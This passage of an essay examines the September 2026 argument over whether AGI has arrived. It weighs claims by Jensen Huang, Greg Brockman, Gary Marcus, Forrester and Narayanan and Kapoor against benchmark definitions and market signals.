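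ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores, which is a sensible way to handle the dispute. Skeptics could have accused it of changing the test to help OpenAI if it had quietly replaced the standard scaffold with the adapter, and OpenAI could have complained that the test measured an artificial handicap if ARC Prize had refused to report the second score. But a bet worded as "at least 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3" still doesn't specify which score counts, so anyone who uses a benchmark as a milestone has to name the scaffold as well as the score.

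### The quarrel of September 2026

OpenAI's launch of Astra on September 3 also started a much louder argument about AGI. Spyglass reported that at a press briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark scores and didn't mention AGI.

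Jensen Huang was less cautious. In the September 6 post in which he declared AGI, he also promised that another 400,000 GPUs, the chips Nvidia sells for AI, would come online next. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, and had its own reasons to call the town "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

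These interests are a good reason to ask for evidence, and Huang gave none, but they don't make the claim false. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in which he called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace. He and Huang could both be right, since a system can be dangerous whether or not it is AGI.

Marcus had reacted to Astra before Huang's post. Two members of a physics forum, including gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, copied out his "hot take". Marcus thought the model looked impressive and was probably a real advance. He was especially pleased that it seemed to build symbolic models of its environment, representing the rules of a game in a compact logical form, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needed such models.

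Knowing something about how Astra worked made Marcus more impressed. This is the opposite of the AI effect. As in the Bayes example, the way a system passes a test can be evidence for general ability as well as against it. Marcus still said that success on ARC-AGI wasn't proof of AGI. He called the robustness of the new ability the key question and predicted that Astra would have "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks. That prediction is rather vague, but he made it before anyone had tested the model widely.

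He answered Huang within hours, calling the announcement an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he also wrote that declaring AGI without defining it confuses the debate, and that Astra has made progress in areas such as programming but still doesn't meet conventional definitions of AGI.

Forrester, a research company that advises businesses, then accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. It said he had helped write a definition of AGI but had "shifted the debate" to the harder tasks in his bet with Brundage.

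Forrester has the order wrong. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-wrote with many others, came out the year after he and Brundage announced their bet. Marcus didn't invent the harder tasks in response to Astra or even to the definition.

But Forrester is right that the two standards are very different. The definition sets AGI at the level of a well-educated adult, and the prize-level tasks go far beyond that. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) conflated the two by presenting the ten tasks, including writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, as things a well-educated adult can do.

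Marcus and Brundage treated eight successes as strong evidence that a system is general, but they didn't say that fewer would prove it isn't. If Marcus uses the list to show that Astra isn't AGI, he gives failure more weight than the terms he and Brundage set support.

He would do better to use the definition he signed. It divides intelligence into ten components, based on a psychological theory of human abilities, and each counts for 10 percent of the total. Other people can therefore check where a system falls short. The total alone can mislead, because a system with perfect scores on nine components and zero on long-term memory would still get 90 percent.

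Forrester recorded its criteria in August 2025, so it can't have made them up to suit Astra, but they are very lenient. It defined AGI as software that acts autonomously across domains, yet its first stage, "competent AGI", only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision. A system can therefore reach that stage without being very autonomous or very general. Forrester also wrote that this stage had arrived a year earlier than anyone thought possible, although its own forecast had been 2026 to 2030.

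### Proponents lower the bar

Huang's statements over three years show that a proponent can also change the test. HotNews' *Inteligența artificială generală a sosit* reports that in 2023 he described AGI as software that could pass tests approximating normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, and that he expected it within five years.

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang about an AI system that could start, grow and run a billion-dollar company. Huang said that AGI had been achieved, but he had in mind an app that briefly went viral and then faded, which is a much easier test than running a company. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, as R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reported. By September he was announcing AGI again, without any test. TechRadar's *Forget Skynet, the AI we already have is dangerous enough* reports that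 he has also said AGI doesn't really matter.

A better argument would have been that AI had met his 2023 definition two years early, since leading models pass many exams written for people. Skeptics would have replied that exams are poor proxies, but both sides would have known what they were arguing about.

Brockman's case is less clear. In the spring of 2026 he said he was "70 to 80% there", and that AGI would be able to do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer, although its abilities would remain uneven. In September he said he personally thought "we are there". Astra is a large improvement, so he may have changed his estimate without changing his test. He could show this by naming the tasks that AI couldn't do in the spring and Astra can do now.

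His colleague Sam Altman said in late 2025 that AGI "kinda went whooshing by", according to NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*. That conflicts with Brockman's estimate that 20 to 30 percent of the work remained. NDTV also quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that people were watering down the definition of AGI, partly to raise money.

Scientists disagree about whether the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI) has changed. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AGI was already here. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, including Marcus, replied that this conclusion depended on redefining the term. They said that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that some people had replaced this with benchmark scores or a share of economically useful work.

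Their history is reasonable, but the older definitions don't settle the argument. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a broad range of environments. We can use that definition to judge whether one system is more intelligent than another, but it sets no threshold for AGI, so neither side can prove whether AI has met the original standard. In March 2026, Legg and others at Google DeepMind proposed a new framework for measuring progress, as Fortune (2026) reported, which suggests that Legg also saw a need for something more precise.

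The history of the word "general" also favors the proponents. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in January, the writer Robin Sloan argued that AGI had arrived because language models are general in a way that earlier AI systems weren't. AlphaGo was trained for Go and AlphaFold for proteins, but a language model can do thousands of things. In an essay that *Summits and Goalposts* quotes, the researcher Helen Toner writes that around 2006 people used the term "AGI" mainly to distinguish a possible future technology from narrow programs such as spam filters. Today's best systems meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'.

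Some people in 2006 meant only "not narrow", and others meant "as capable as people at nearly everything", so critics and proponents can each cite an old definition when they accuse the other side of moving the test. Today's models pass under the first definition, and a critic who asks for more has raised that standard. A proponent who accepts today's models has lowered the standard set by the second.

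### The view that AGI isn't a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think both sides are looking for a clear moment of arrival that AGI won't have. Their 2025 essay on Normal Tech compares AGI with the first nuclear weapon, which was a real milestone because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and it immediately affected the war and world politics. They don't expect any particular level of AI ability to stand out when a system reaches it, or a company's announcement of AGI to give businesses and governments a reason to act differently.

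Narayanan and Kapoor gave o3 as an example. A more capable version would beat any person at chess, because it could download and run a chess program. It might satisfy several definitions of AGI and still do badly at many real jobs. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but they define it by the properties of the system. Those effects also depend on products, training, laws and how companies reorganize, so Narayanan and Kapoor think people will be able to identify AGI only in retrospect.

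They published their argument more than a year before Astra, which weakens any accusation that they abandoned the test just as AI was about to meet it. They also predicted that companies would have enormous incentives to declare AGI. The events of September fit their view fairly well. Huang's announcement got more than 10 million views by the next morning, but employers learned nothing new from it about which jobs Astra could do.

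Investors didn't treat it as a turning point either. When American markets reopened two days later, Nvidia's shares fell 2 percent, while shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15 percent. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that share prices are a confusing measure and that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are a cleaner one. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about one point to real rates.

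Real rates have risen by three or four percentage points since 2021, but Halperin attributes part of this to spending on data centers, and Astra's release added little. He also cites a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term government bond yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. Interest rates reflect investors' expectations rather than AI's actual abilities, and those expectations could be wrong.

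Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they say that rapid economic effects are completely inconsistent with past experience. Their evidence is that electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread. Three examples can't rule out that AI will spread faster, and AI might speed up its own adoption by writing the software and training materials that companies need. The bets on economic growth and employment test this part of their argument much better than any declaration of AGI.

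Their main argument is also compatible with narrower milestones. If an AI system could reliably write code that nobody had to check, software companies would reorganize their work, whether or not anyone called the system AGI. Governments would have a similar reason to act if a model could break into well-defended computer networks without help. Tests for abilities like these need a pass mark and a named scaffold, but not a definition of AGI.
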